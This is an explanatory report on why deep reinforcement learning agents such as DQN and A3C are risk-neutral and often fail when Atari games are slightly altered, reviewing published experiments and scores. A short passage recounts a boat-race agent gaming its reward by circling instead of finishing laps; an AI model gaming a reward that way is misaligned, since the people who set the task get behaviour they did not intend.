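# Brittleness and risk insensitivity in deep reinforcement learning, from DQN and A3C onwards

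## What is the claim about DQN and A3C?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. Two algorithms from the company DeepMind became standard reference points in the field. In 2015, DQN (deep Q-network) learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the screen pixels and the score. In 2016, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) learned Atari games faster than DQN and on cheaper hardware.

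A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments for testing the safety of such agents. In the section on distributional shift, roughly the problem of an agent meeting conditions that differ from those in its training, they wrote that deep reinforcement learning algorithms "are insensitive to risk" and usually do not cope well with such shifts. The sentence cites the papers that introduced DQN and A3C.

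A few paragraphs earlier, Leike and colleagues made a stronger claim about reinforcement learning in general. They wrote that classical algorithms maximise return in a way that ignores risk, and that the resulting policies "may be brittle even under slight perturbations of the environmental parameters". They present indifference to risk as a cause of brittleness, not just as a second fault in the same agents. They also ran a small experiment in which Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, did badly once the layout of a grid changed.

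### Reinforcement learning and the Atari games

The A3C paper, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016), describes the standard setting. At each time step, the agent receives a state, selects an action, and gets back the next state and a single number, the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The process continues until the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the end of a game, and then starts again. Each run is called an episode.

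Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a starting state, which may be random. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on:

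Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less. Leike and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for their agents, so a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now.

The same policy can produce different returns on different occasions, because the environment or the policy itself may be random. A value function gives the average return. The value of a state is the expected return from following the policy from that state, and the value of an action (usually written Q, hence the name DQN) is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. DQN learns action values and picks the action with the highest one, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. A3C learns a policy directly and uses a value function to judge how its choices turned out.

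DQN and A3C both learned on the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), software built around Stella, an emulator of the 1977 Atari 2600 games console. The console has 128 bytes of memory, a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and a joystick and single button that allow 18 different inputs. The software turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem by reading the score and detecting when the game ends. The reward at each step is usually the change in score since the previous frame.

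In Breakout, the example used here, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for these environments, the game needs only four actions (do nothing, fire, right, left), and the points for a brick depend on its colour. The screen gives only a partial observation of the game's state, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

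Bellemare and colleagues knew the danger of training and testing on the same data, so they proposed that researchers tune a method on a few games and test it on games not used in the tuning. They used five training games and fifty test games. But on every test game the agent learned from scratch for 5,000 episodes, and its score came from 500 further episodes without learning. Only the algorithm's settings carried over from the training games. When one of their methods did reasonably well on the training games and much worse on the test games, they judged it "less robust" than the others, using the word to describe the learning method. This way of testing doesn't show whether a learned policy survives a change to its own game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) later counted DQN among the platform's high-profile successes in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, and showed how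 diverse the evaluation methods used on the platform had become.

### What can shift

In a companion article, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, gave a homely example of distributional shift: an agent that trained in sunshine should adapt when it rains. The definition is easy to grasp but it covers very different events. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by asking which part of the interaction has changed. They take a single step, with its state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, and write the joint probability of the five as a product:

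p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor comes from its own mechanism, and a distributional shift occurs when at least one mechanism differs between the two situations being compared. The first factor, p(s), counts as a separate mechanism only at the start of an episode, because every later state follows from the previous step. The scheme therefore has five places where something can change. The examples from Breakout illustrate the scheme.

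| What changes | What it governs | An example in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s₀) | How an episode begins | The game opens with half of the bricks already gone |
| Transition dynamics, p(s′ \| s, a) | What follows from an action | The ball leaves the paddle at twice the speed |
| Reward, p(r \| s, a, s′) | What an event is worth | Every brick brings one point, whatever its colour |
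| Observation, p(o \| s) | How a given position looks to the agent | The picture arrives a few pixels too far to the left |
| Policy implementation, p(a \| s, o) | How the computer runs the trained policy | Coarser rounding of the network's outputs tips a near-tie between left and right |

Wibowo and colleagues treat a fixed change of appearance as part of the initial state, so a new background colour in Breakout belongs in the first row, although many people would call it a change in what the agent sees. A background that flickers during play belongs to the dynamics. They reserve the observation row for changes to the camera or sensor, including noise. Interference with an action after the policy has selected it also counts as a change in dynamics, because the same choice then has different consequences. The Atari software has a setting that does this, called sticky actions, in which the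 emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. The Farama Foundation lists versions of Breakout with a repeat probability of 0.25 and matching versions without sticky actions.

A change in reward is an unusual case because a policy that has stopped learning receives no reward signal. If Breakout's point values changed, the policy would play much as before, apart from any effect of seeing different score digits on the screen. It might still score worse, because a different way of playing would now earn more points.

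Much of the variation within a game does not count as a shift. In Breakout, the wall thins out as play proceeds, so late positions look very different from early ones, but the rules that generate them stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues make the same point with obstacles that move one cell per step. The agent sees something new each time, but the mechanism is constant. A shift would occur if the obstacles started moving two cells per step.

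The original programmers also built altered versions into the Atari games. A game flavour is one combination of a game's mode and difficulty settings. The Farama Foundation lists twelve modes and two difficulties for Breakout, which makes 24 flavours. It notes that modes and difficulties may differ in their dynamics. A single switch can alter several of the five mechanisms at once, so a lower score on a new flavour shows that the policy is brittle but not which alteration caused the drop.

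Distinguishing between kinds of change matters because an agent can cope with one and fail at another. Wibowo and colleagues report benchmark results for PPO, a later and widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot. The trained policy earned a return of 5,751 when undisturbed, 901 with random noise in its observations, and 3,790 with noise of the same standard deviation in its actions. They point out that equal standard deviations need not mean equally severe disturbances, so the comparison does not prove that observations are the weaker spot in general. It is still a good reason to distrust any claim that an agent is "robust" or "brittle" if the claim doesn't specify the kind of change.

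### What each half of the claim needs as evidence

Risk here means the spread of possible returns. Suppose one action always earns 10 points and another earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both average 10 points, so a risk-neutral agent, which ranks actions only by expected return, ranks them equally. If the larger prize were 22, this agent would prefer the gamble. A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability, so it would prefer the certain 10 points to the original gamble and perhaps to the improved one.

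A3C's objective shows that it is risk-neutral, without any need to run it. Mnih and colleagues state that the agent's goal is to maximise the expected return from each state. An expectation is an average that weights each outcome by its probability, so the objective takes no account of how widely the returns are spread around that average. The same holds for DQN, whose action values are also expected returns. A3C's objective adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, to keep the agent exploring, but the returns still enter it as an average. A risk-neutral agent will still avoid a dangerous place if accidents there lower its average return enough, but it gives bad outcomes no extra weight for being bad.

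Brittleness cannot be settled in this way. No line in the objective of DQN or A3C dictates what the network will do with a screen unlike any it has met. It might respond sensibly, because the new screen resembles old ones in the respects that matter, or it might not, and somebody has to change the game and look. The simplest test is zero-shot evaluation, in which the agent faces the changed task without any further training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the usual yardstick, the generalisation gap:

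gap = performance in the training conditions − performance in the test conditions

The gap measures only how much an agent's score drops when the game changes, so it has to be read alongside the scores themselves. An agent that scores 300 in training and 100 on the altered game has a gap of 200, while an agent that scores 5 on both has a gap of zero despite doing worse on each.

The two citations seem to support the claim about risk better than the claim about brittleness. They are adequate for insensitivity to risk, because the A3C paper states the algorithm's objective. For brittleness they only identify the algorithms, since neither paper reports how an agent trained on an Atari game scored after the game was altered. A3C did also learn to explore randomly generated 3D mazes, but there the variety came during training. Leike and colleagues excluded such variety from their own test because,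 they argued, agents trained on many variants of the grid would not need very strong generalisation to handle one more. The second half of their sentence may well be true, but "usually" makes it a claim about frequency, and the evidence for that has to come from other experiments that test agents on altered games.

Brittleness and risk insensitivity are also logically independent. A risk-neutral agent that had learned what matters in Breakout could still play well if the ball moved faster. A risk-averse agent might fail at that speed if its caution covered only the dangers present in training. Experiments are therefore also needed to show whether risk aversion helps when conditions differ from training.

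### Robustness and specification

Leike and colleagues divide the safety problems of reinforcement learning into two families, and this division sets the limits of this report's subject. Each of their environments has a reward function, which gives the agent its reward, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. They call a difference between the two functions a specification problem. In their boat race, the agent should complete laps, but it is rewarded for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained agents earned that reward by moving back and forth on the track instead of finishing the race, so the fault was in the reward function.

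When the two functions are identical, the problem is one of robustness, because the reward is right but the conditions make it hard to earn. Distributional shift is a robustness problem, and so is the brittleness of Atari agents. If the ball in Breakout moves faster, the score is still exactly what the agent should pursue. Insensitivity to risk also belongs here when it is treated as Leike and colleagues treated it, as a suspected source of brittle play. Someone who objected to a wide spread of scores in itself would be objecting to expected return as the thing to maximise, which is close to a specification problem.

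They also argued that specification deserves higher priority than robustness. A more robust agent would collect more reward, so every agent has an incentive to become more robust, but a faulty reward function gives an agent no incentive to correct the fault. This argument works for an agent that keeps learning after its environment changes, or that can foresee the change. DQN and A3C, as researchers usually test them, do neither. All the reward they learn from comes from the unaltered game, where a policy that would survive a faster ball earns no more than one that would not, and they have stopped learning by the time the ball speeds up.

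## How do DQN and A3C learn, and what did their scores show?

DQN's developers used the same network design and settings for all 49 Atari games, but trained a new network from scratch on each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. This is not brittleness in the sense relevant here, since an agent that has only seen Breakout can't be expected to know the rules of Pong. The method goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which reported state-of-the-art results on six of seven games. Later work, including *AI Safety Gridworlds*, usually cites the 2015 version.

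### How DQN chooses an action

The software shrinks each colour screen to a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives a stack of the last four pictures, which shows the direction of the ball in Breakout as well as its position. DQN has no other memory of the game in progress, so the trained network produces the same output whenever it receives the same four pictures.

The network is convolutional, so its first layers slide small filters across the picture. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the layers: 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 by 4, then 64 of 3 by 3, then 512 units that each draw on the whole picture. The last layer outputs an estimated value for each valid action, of which Breakout has four, and DQN normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The emulator repeats that action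 for four frames before DQN chooses again, so at 60 frames per second DQN makes 15 decisions per second.

### How DQN learns

DQN learns by comparing two estimates of the same quantity. One is the network's current estimate Q(s, a; θ) of the value of the action it took, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. DQN forms the other estimate, called the target, one step later, when it knows the reward r and the next state s′:

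target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), where the maximum is over the next actions a′

loss = average of (target − Q(s, a; θ))²

Training changes the parameters θ to reduce the loss, and θ⁻ is an older copy of those parameters. If the episode ends at s′, the target is r because there is no future reward to add.

Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 2.0 in some Breakout position. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best action in the next position has an estimated value of 1.5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. The estimate was 0.485 below the target, so the update raises it a little. The higher value is then used in the target for the previous position, so the effect of a reward gradually spreads back to the moves that led to it.

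This procedure is unstable with a neural network, so DQN uses two devices to stabilize it. The first is the replay memory, which stores the last million steps of play. After every four steps, DQN draws 32 stored steps at random and learns from them (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*). Without the replay memory, the network would learn from long runs of nearly identical pictures. Disabling it caused a severe deterioration in performance, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. The second device is the target network, the older copy θ⁻. DQN refreshes it only every 10,000 steps, so the target does not shift with every small change to θ.

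DQN explores using the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued one otherwise. Over the first million steps, ε falls from 1 to 0.1, where it stays. Training lasts 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues put at about 38 days of play at normal speed.

### How A3C learns

A3C learns from several copies of the game played at once, instead of from a replay memory. In Mnih and colleagues' experiments, 16 processes on one machine each played their own copy and updated one shared network. The copies are likely to be at different points in the game, so their combined experience is varied. The method is called "asynchronous" because no process waits for the others before applying its update.

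The network has two kinds of output. One gives a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. This is the actor. The other gives V(s), an estimate of the present state's value. This is the critic. After a few steps of play (five in the speed comparisons with DQN), A3C computes an advantage for each action it took:

A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

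The terms before the minus sign estimate the outcome by combining the k rewards the agent received with the critic's estimate for the state it reached. V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate at the start, and the advantage is the difference between the two. Suppose a Breakout position has a value of 3.0. Over the next five steps, the agent breaks one brick, on the third step, and reaches a position with a value of 2.5. The advantage is 0.99² × 1 + 0.99⁵ × 2.5 − 3.0, or about 0.36. The outcome was slightly better than the critic's initial estimate, so A3C makes the agent's first action slightly more likely.

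The update follows the direction

∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A + β ∇H(π(sₜ))

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The first term raises that probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. A simpler algorithm would multiply by the return itself. In a game where all rewards are positive, it would then push up every action it happened to take, good or bad, and only the differences in the size of the push would teach it anything. Subtracting the value V(sₜ), the baseline, leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but makes it much less noisy.

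The second term is the entropy bonus. The entropy H measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. It is zero when one action is certain and about 1.39 when four actions are equally likely. Mnih and colleagues found that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling on one action too early. They set its weight β to 0.01 for the Atari games.

### Training choices

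Reward clipping is the most important of several decisions that look like engineering details but affect what the agents learn. DQN limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1 before learning from it. Scores vary widely between Atari games, and clipping makes it easier to use the same settings for all of them. Atari points are whole numbers, so every gain becomes 1 and every loss becomes −1. A DQN agent in Breakout therefore learns as if each brick were worth the same, although its published score counts the real points. It gets no extra reward for hitting the more valuable bricks, and in other games a large loss counts the same as a small one.

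DQN also clips the error, which is the difference between the target and the current estimate. When the error exceeds 1 in either direction, the penalty grows in proportion to the error instead of its square. A single very surprising outcome therefore changes the estimate less than it would under the formula above.

A third design choice in DQN was to end a training episode whenever the player lost a life, even in the many games that give the player several, although test episodes ran for the whole game. The target after a lost life is therefore just the last reward, as if no more points could follow. Machado and colleagues write that this may teach an agent to avoid "death", but they also cite a finding that it can make performance worse. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the number of lives is game-specific information.

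Both algorithms use a discount factor of 0.99 per decision. At 15 decisions per second, a reward a minute away counts for about one ten-thousandth of an immediate one. The agents are therefore trained to maximise something rather different from the total score researchers use to judge them. Even so, Machado and colleagues report that agents generally score better with discounting.

### The published scores

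To compare games with very different scoring systems, researchers express an agent's score on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, giving DQN a human-normalized score of 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need thousands of actions to find its first reward, DQN scored 0 points and the human tester scored 4,367.

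DQN is best known for reaching human level on 29 of 49 games, where human level means at least 75% of the human score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates this result by describing it as exceeding human-level performance. In the game-by-game figures that Nair and colleagues list, DQN beat the human outright on 23 games. Each score also comes from a single training run, using the network that scored best at regular checks during that run. Machado and colleagues object that this procedure hides unstable learning, and that a run's best score is a biased estimate of how good the agent is unless somebody tests that network again.

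Mnih and colleagues evaluated A3C on 57 games, using the final network rather than the best one. Their comparison with DQN, which has results for 49 of those games, is below.

| Agent | Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days on a graphics processor | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| A3C | 1 day on 16 processor cores | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C | 4 days on 16 processor cores | 496.8% | 116.6% |
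| A3C with a recurrent network | 4 days on 16 processor cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

The recurrent version has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. A few games with huge scores pull the means far above the medians. A3C's claim to have passed the previous state of the art depends on the mean, because by the median, a DQN variant that replays the more informative steps more often was still ahead, at 127.6%. A3C also failed on some games that DQN played well. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, A3C scored 0.1 and DQN scored 25.8.

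The "robustness and stability" section of the A3C paper concerns training. Mnih and colleagues trained A3C on five games with 50 different learning rates and random starting networks, and found that good scores did not require a lucky choice of either. They also trained agents on four versions of a car-racing simulator, with a slow or fast car and with or without opponents. A3C reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score on all four. The paper reports no test of an agent trained with the slow car and then given the fast one, though this would have been easy to run.

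The closest thing to a test of generalisation outside Atari is a maze task called Labyrinth. Every episode placed the agent in a newly generated maze of rooms and corridors for 60 seconds. It earned 1 point for each apple and 10 for entering a portal, which moved it to a random place in the maze and restored the apples. The best plan is to find the portal and keep going back to it, which requires learning the layout of a maze the agent has never seen. A recurrent A3C agent averaged about 50 points from the pixels alone. Mnih and colleagues call its strategy reasonable, but they give no human or random score for comparison. All the mazes came from one generator, so the task involved no distributional shift. Still, memorising routes would not have worked, so the paper is a slightly odd citation for poor generalisation.

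### Why the emulator rewards memorising

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator is deterministic too. In the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions almost always led to the same outcome. A program could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it without using what was on the screen. Researchers call this an open-loop policy, in contrast to a closed-loop policy, which reacts to the screen.

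Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute that is designed to memorise sequences of actions. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has met, follows the best sequence found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. It does not recognise when two positions are similar. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it still beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

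DQN sees only four pictures and has no count of the steps so far, so it can't memorise an instruction such as "press left on step 212". But it could learn the right action for each screen on a familiar route without learning anything that applies to other screens. In a deterministic game those screens would keep coming back, so its score would make it look more skilled than it was.

The original evaluation of DQN included a precaution against this, now known as no-op starts. Each test episode began with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30. Machado and colleagues consider this precaution weak. The delay makes no difference in Freeway, and once the delay ends, any game is as deterministic as before. There are at most 31 different openings, so a Brute-like method still does well.

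### Starting from a human's position

Nair and colleagues introduced a harder test, called human starts, to measure how well an agent copes with states it may not have met in training. They took 100 positions from a professional's play of each game and let the agent continue from each one. Only the points the agent won itself counted.

DQN did much worse with human starts than with no-op starts. In the game-by-game figures, it reached 75% of the human score on 19 games with human starts, down from 29 with no-op starts. It scored below random play on seven games with human starts and none with no-op starts.

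Some of this decline comes from how the scores are calculated. Test episodes lasted at most five minutes with no-op starts and up to 30 minutes with human starts, including the part the human played. The human reference scores also changed. The table gives raw scores for five games, first with no-op starts and then with human starts.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 → 1.6 | 401 → 304 | 32 → 28 |
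| Beam Rider | 364 → 255 | 6,846 → 8,672 | 5,775 → 14,961 |
| Asterix | 210 → 165 | 6,012 → 125 | 8,503 → 7,536 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 → 804 | 3,393 → 246 | 4,757 → 4,556 |
| Zaxxon | 33 → 475 | 4,977 → 831 | 9,173 → 8,443 |

In Beam Rider, DQN's normalised score fell from 120% to 57%, although it won more points than before, because the human made better use of the extra time. In Breakout, some of the bricks may already have been gone when the agent took over. But in Asterix, Wizard of Wor and Zaxxon, DQN lost most of its points, while the human scored about as well as before and random play lost little or even gained. Points could evidently still be won from the new positions, but DQN couldn't play from them.

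van Hasselt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The target in DQN uses the highest of several estimated values, and the highest estimate is often one that happens to be too high. If four actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum will be too high by 0.6 on average. These errors then enter later targets and accumulate. Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network but takes its value from the older copy:

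target = r + γ · Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

The copy will then often give a more realistic value to an action that the current network overrates. The change is small, and its effect depends on the test. These are the median scores on the 49 games.

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | 93.5% | 114.7% | not given |
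| Human starts | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |

DQN's median falls by about half between the two tests and Double DQN's by less than a quarter. Both agents faced the longer episodes and the new reference scores, so those changes are unlikely to explain the difference. van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that Double DQN's solutions generalise appropriately and do not exploit the determinism of the games. The second claim seems too strong, because Double DQN's median also fell. The comparison does show that a similar agent could avoid much of DQN's trouble with human starts. Asterix and Wizard of Wor were also the two games in which van Hasselt and colleagues found DQN's value estimates most unstable, with scores dropping as the estimates rose. Mnih and colleagues list human-start scores in Asterix of 16,837 for Double DQN and 125 for DQN. Bad value estimates and poor generalisation are compatible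 explanations, since a policy may fail in an unfamiliar position because its value estimates there are wrong.

More varied experience also seems to help. Nair and colleagues trained a version of DQN with 100 copies of the game running in parallel. It beat ordinary DQN on 31 of 49 games with no-op starts and on 41 with human starts. They suggest the agent generalised better because it had seen many more states, although it also differed from DQN in other ways, such as the amount of computation.

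The A3C scores in the earlier table all come from human starts, so the paper's main results include a mild test of generalisation. A3C's median of 116.6% means that it did better than the human tester on a typical game when starting from positions a human had reached. It scored 22,140 in Asterix and 24,622 in Zaxxon, two of the games where DQN collapsed. Mnih and colleagues do not give matching no-op scores, so we cannot tell how much the human starts lowered A3C's scores.

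### Sticky actions

Human starts change where an episode begins, but the game that follows is still deterministic. Machado and colleagues therefore used sticky actions to add randomness throughout the episode. On each frame, the emulator has a 0.25 chance of repeating the previous action. For an agent that holds each action for four frames, the effect is usually a short delay. The chance that a new action never takes effect in those four frames is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%.

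They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions, and compared the average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
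| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, so a high score on a deterministic game proves little. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score on every game, while DQN's scores barely changed. A one-frame delay is enough to give the Brute a history it has no record of, and it can't make use of the screen looking almost the same. On the full set of 60 games, Machado and colleagues found lower scores for DQN than in earlier published results on only three: Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

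This experiment shows that DQN can learn to play without relying on exact repetition. Because the agents had sticky actions during training as well as in the final episodes, it doesn't show that a DQN agent trained on the deterministic game would still play well if randomness were added afterwards. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015) that comes closer to testing this, with agents evolved by a different method. Agents trained on the deterministic game did significantly worse under several mild kinds of randomness. Agents trained with some randomness scored lower on the deterministic game but held up better when randomness was added.

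DQN's original evaluation provides evidence against the idea that the agent had only memorised a sequence of button presses. During the no-op tests, it took a random action 5% of the time, or in about 225 of the 4,500 decisions in a full five-minute episode. A fixed sequence would soon have been out of step with the game, yet DQN scored 401 in Breakout under these conditions, so it must have been reacting to the screen and recovering from its own random moves. But those moves mostly led to positions close to familiar ones, and a human's game could lead much further away. Some of DQN's scores, most clearly in Asterix, Wizard of Wor and Zaxxon, seem to have depended on staying near familiar positions.

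## What happens when a trained agent meets a slightly changed game?

Testing an agent on an altered version of a game without further training (zero-shot evaluation) is a stronger test of brittleness than human starts, which leave the game unchanged. The agents in these experiments usually scored lower on the altered version, and some lost nearly all their points. How much of the loss counts as brittleness depends on how well the agent played the original game and whether the new version is harder.

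### New layouts in Breakout

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) compared A3C with their own method on altered versions of Breakout. A Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect between the objects in a game, such as a ball bouncing off a paddle, and uses those rules to plan its moves. It receives a list of objects instead of raw pixels, so to make the comparison fairer, the researchers also trained an A3C agent whose input marked the shapes on the screen and the parts of the paddle.

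A3C learned on a standard layout, and the Schema Network learned on a smaller one. Both then played four new versions without further training. Players lost points each time they lost a ball, so scores could be negative.

| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
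| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere after a hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The raised paddle is the most informative change because the best way to play stays almost the same. The Schema Network scored about as well as before, so the change did not make the game noticeably harder. The other three changes require new tactics, such as aiming around the wall or working out which ball will land first. An agent could play ordinary Breakout very well without needing to learn these.

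The A3C figures are still weak evidence. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had in its original evaluation. Its training was also unreliable, and Kansky and colleagues averaged the best two of five runs, which inflates its scores. The biggest problem is the missing score on the standard layout. The generalisation gap can't be calculated without it, and an agent that had never learned to play Breakout properly would also have done badly on the variants. The results also varied enormously. With the raised paddle, the image-only agent averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 20.

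In a further experiment, both methods trained until their scores stopped improving, which partly answers the objection about training time. Good bricks, in six colours, earned a point, and bad bricks, in two colours, lost one. The bad bricks appeared in random positions during training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad bricks on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, while A3C averaged −3.8 from the image and 1.6 with the extra information about objects. Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C had no preference for the good side. That may be right, but the standard deviations ran from 4 to 8 points, and again there is no training score for comparison.

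### New scenery in Breakout

A later experiment with A3C supplies the missing score. Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained a recurrent A3C agent to over 400 points in ordinary Breakout. They then made four new versions by drawing on the background:

- a rectangle the size of a brick, in a fixed place
- a square that moves between three places, once every 1,000 steps
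- green lines of various sizes
- diagonal lines on the left side of the screen

None of these drawings affects the ball, the paddle or the bricks, yet the agent scored no more than 3 points on any of the new versions. Random play scores about 1.7 in Breakout, so the agent had lost almost all its skill.

The researchers also found a way to restore the agent's play without retraining it. They trained a separate neural network to redraw each altered screen as an ordinary Breakout screen and let the agent play from the redrawn screens. The agent in this test had scored 302 in the ordinary game.

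| Background | Score from the altered screen | Score from the redrawn screen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The policy could therefore still play each version as long as the picture looked like the ones it was trained on. The redrawing didn't need to be perfect, since it sometimes added or removed bricks. Another redrawing method, however, scored only 26 points with the fixed rectangle. The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated, because Gamrian and Goldberg checked the redrawing network repeatedly during its training and kept the version that gave the highest game score. But this selection can hardly explain the difference between 0 and 300.

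A better reason for caution is how the researchers chose the changes. They looked for modifications that would matter to the algorithm but not to a human player, so the four backgrounds are examples of failure and not a fair sample of small visual changes. The results show that A3C can fail completely when nothing relevant to the game has changed, but not how often this happens.

The pair found a similar failure in Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game, using A2C. The agent scored over 10,000 points on the first level and nothing on the next three. The driving rules stay the same across levels, but the scenery and road width change, and some later levels have sharper bends. Redrawing the screen to resemble level 1 raised the scores to 5,350 on levels 2 and 3 and 2,050 on level 4. The redrawing caused part of the remaining loss by turning colourful bonus cars, worth 1,000 points each, into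 ordinary red ones, which the agent had learned to avoid.

### A filled line in Amidar

Unfamiliar positions differ in how far they are from an agent's experience. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to sort them. They begin with two requirements for good performance in a state s:

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β

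Here v_π(s) is the value of the state under the agent's policy π, v̂(s) is the agent's own estimate of that value, and v*(s) is the highest value any policy could achieve. The thresholds δ and β are small positive numbers. The agent must therefore estimate v_π(s) accurately and play nearly as well as possible.

*Repetition* means meeting both requirements in the states the agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start. *Interpolation* means meeting them in states the agent could reach but normally doesn't. *Extrapolation* means meeting them in valid states that no sequence of actions can reach from the usual start. The formal definitions of interpolation and extrapolation use action values, so the requirements apply to every action in a state. An ordinary test score measures only repetition, while human starts measure interpolation. The scheme doesn't cover changes to the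 rules of the game, which Witty and colleagues treat as transferring knowledge to a new task.

The researchers tested extrapolation on Amidar, a game a little like Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of lines and scores the first time it completes each segment, while five enemies patrol the same grid. They wrote their own version of the game so they could alter its state directly. Their agent was a DQN with several later improvements, including Double DQN's correction to the learning target.

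In their main example, they filled in one line segment before the game began and changed nothing else. This position can't occur in normal play, because every segment is unfilled while the player is at the start. The agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level, even though the game should be no harder with one segment fewer to complete.

A single example could be a fluke, so they also varied the number of filled segments, the player's starting place, the positions and number of enemies, and the lines on the board. The agent did worst when they filled between one and four segments or moved the player. It often stood still until an enemy caught it, sometimes without completing a single segment. These positions were playable, since an agent trained with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and one trained with random starting places earned 90%. The test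 with missing enemies is harder to interpret, because an agent trained under those conditions earned only 14%, even though removing enemies ought to make the game easier.

The agent also failed the requirement of accurate judgement. In the normal game, its estimates were too low about as often as they were too high. In the altered positions and those taken from human players, they were consistently too high, and rewards were lowest in the conditions where the agent overestimated most.

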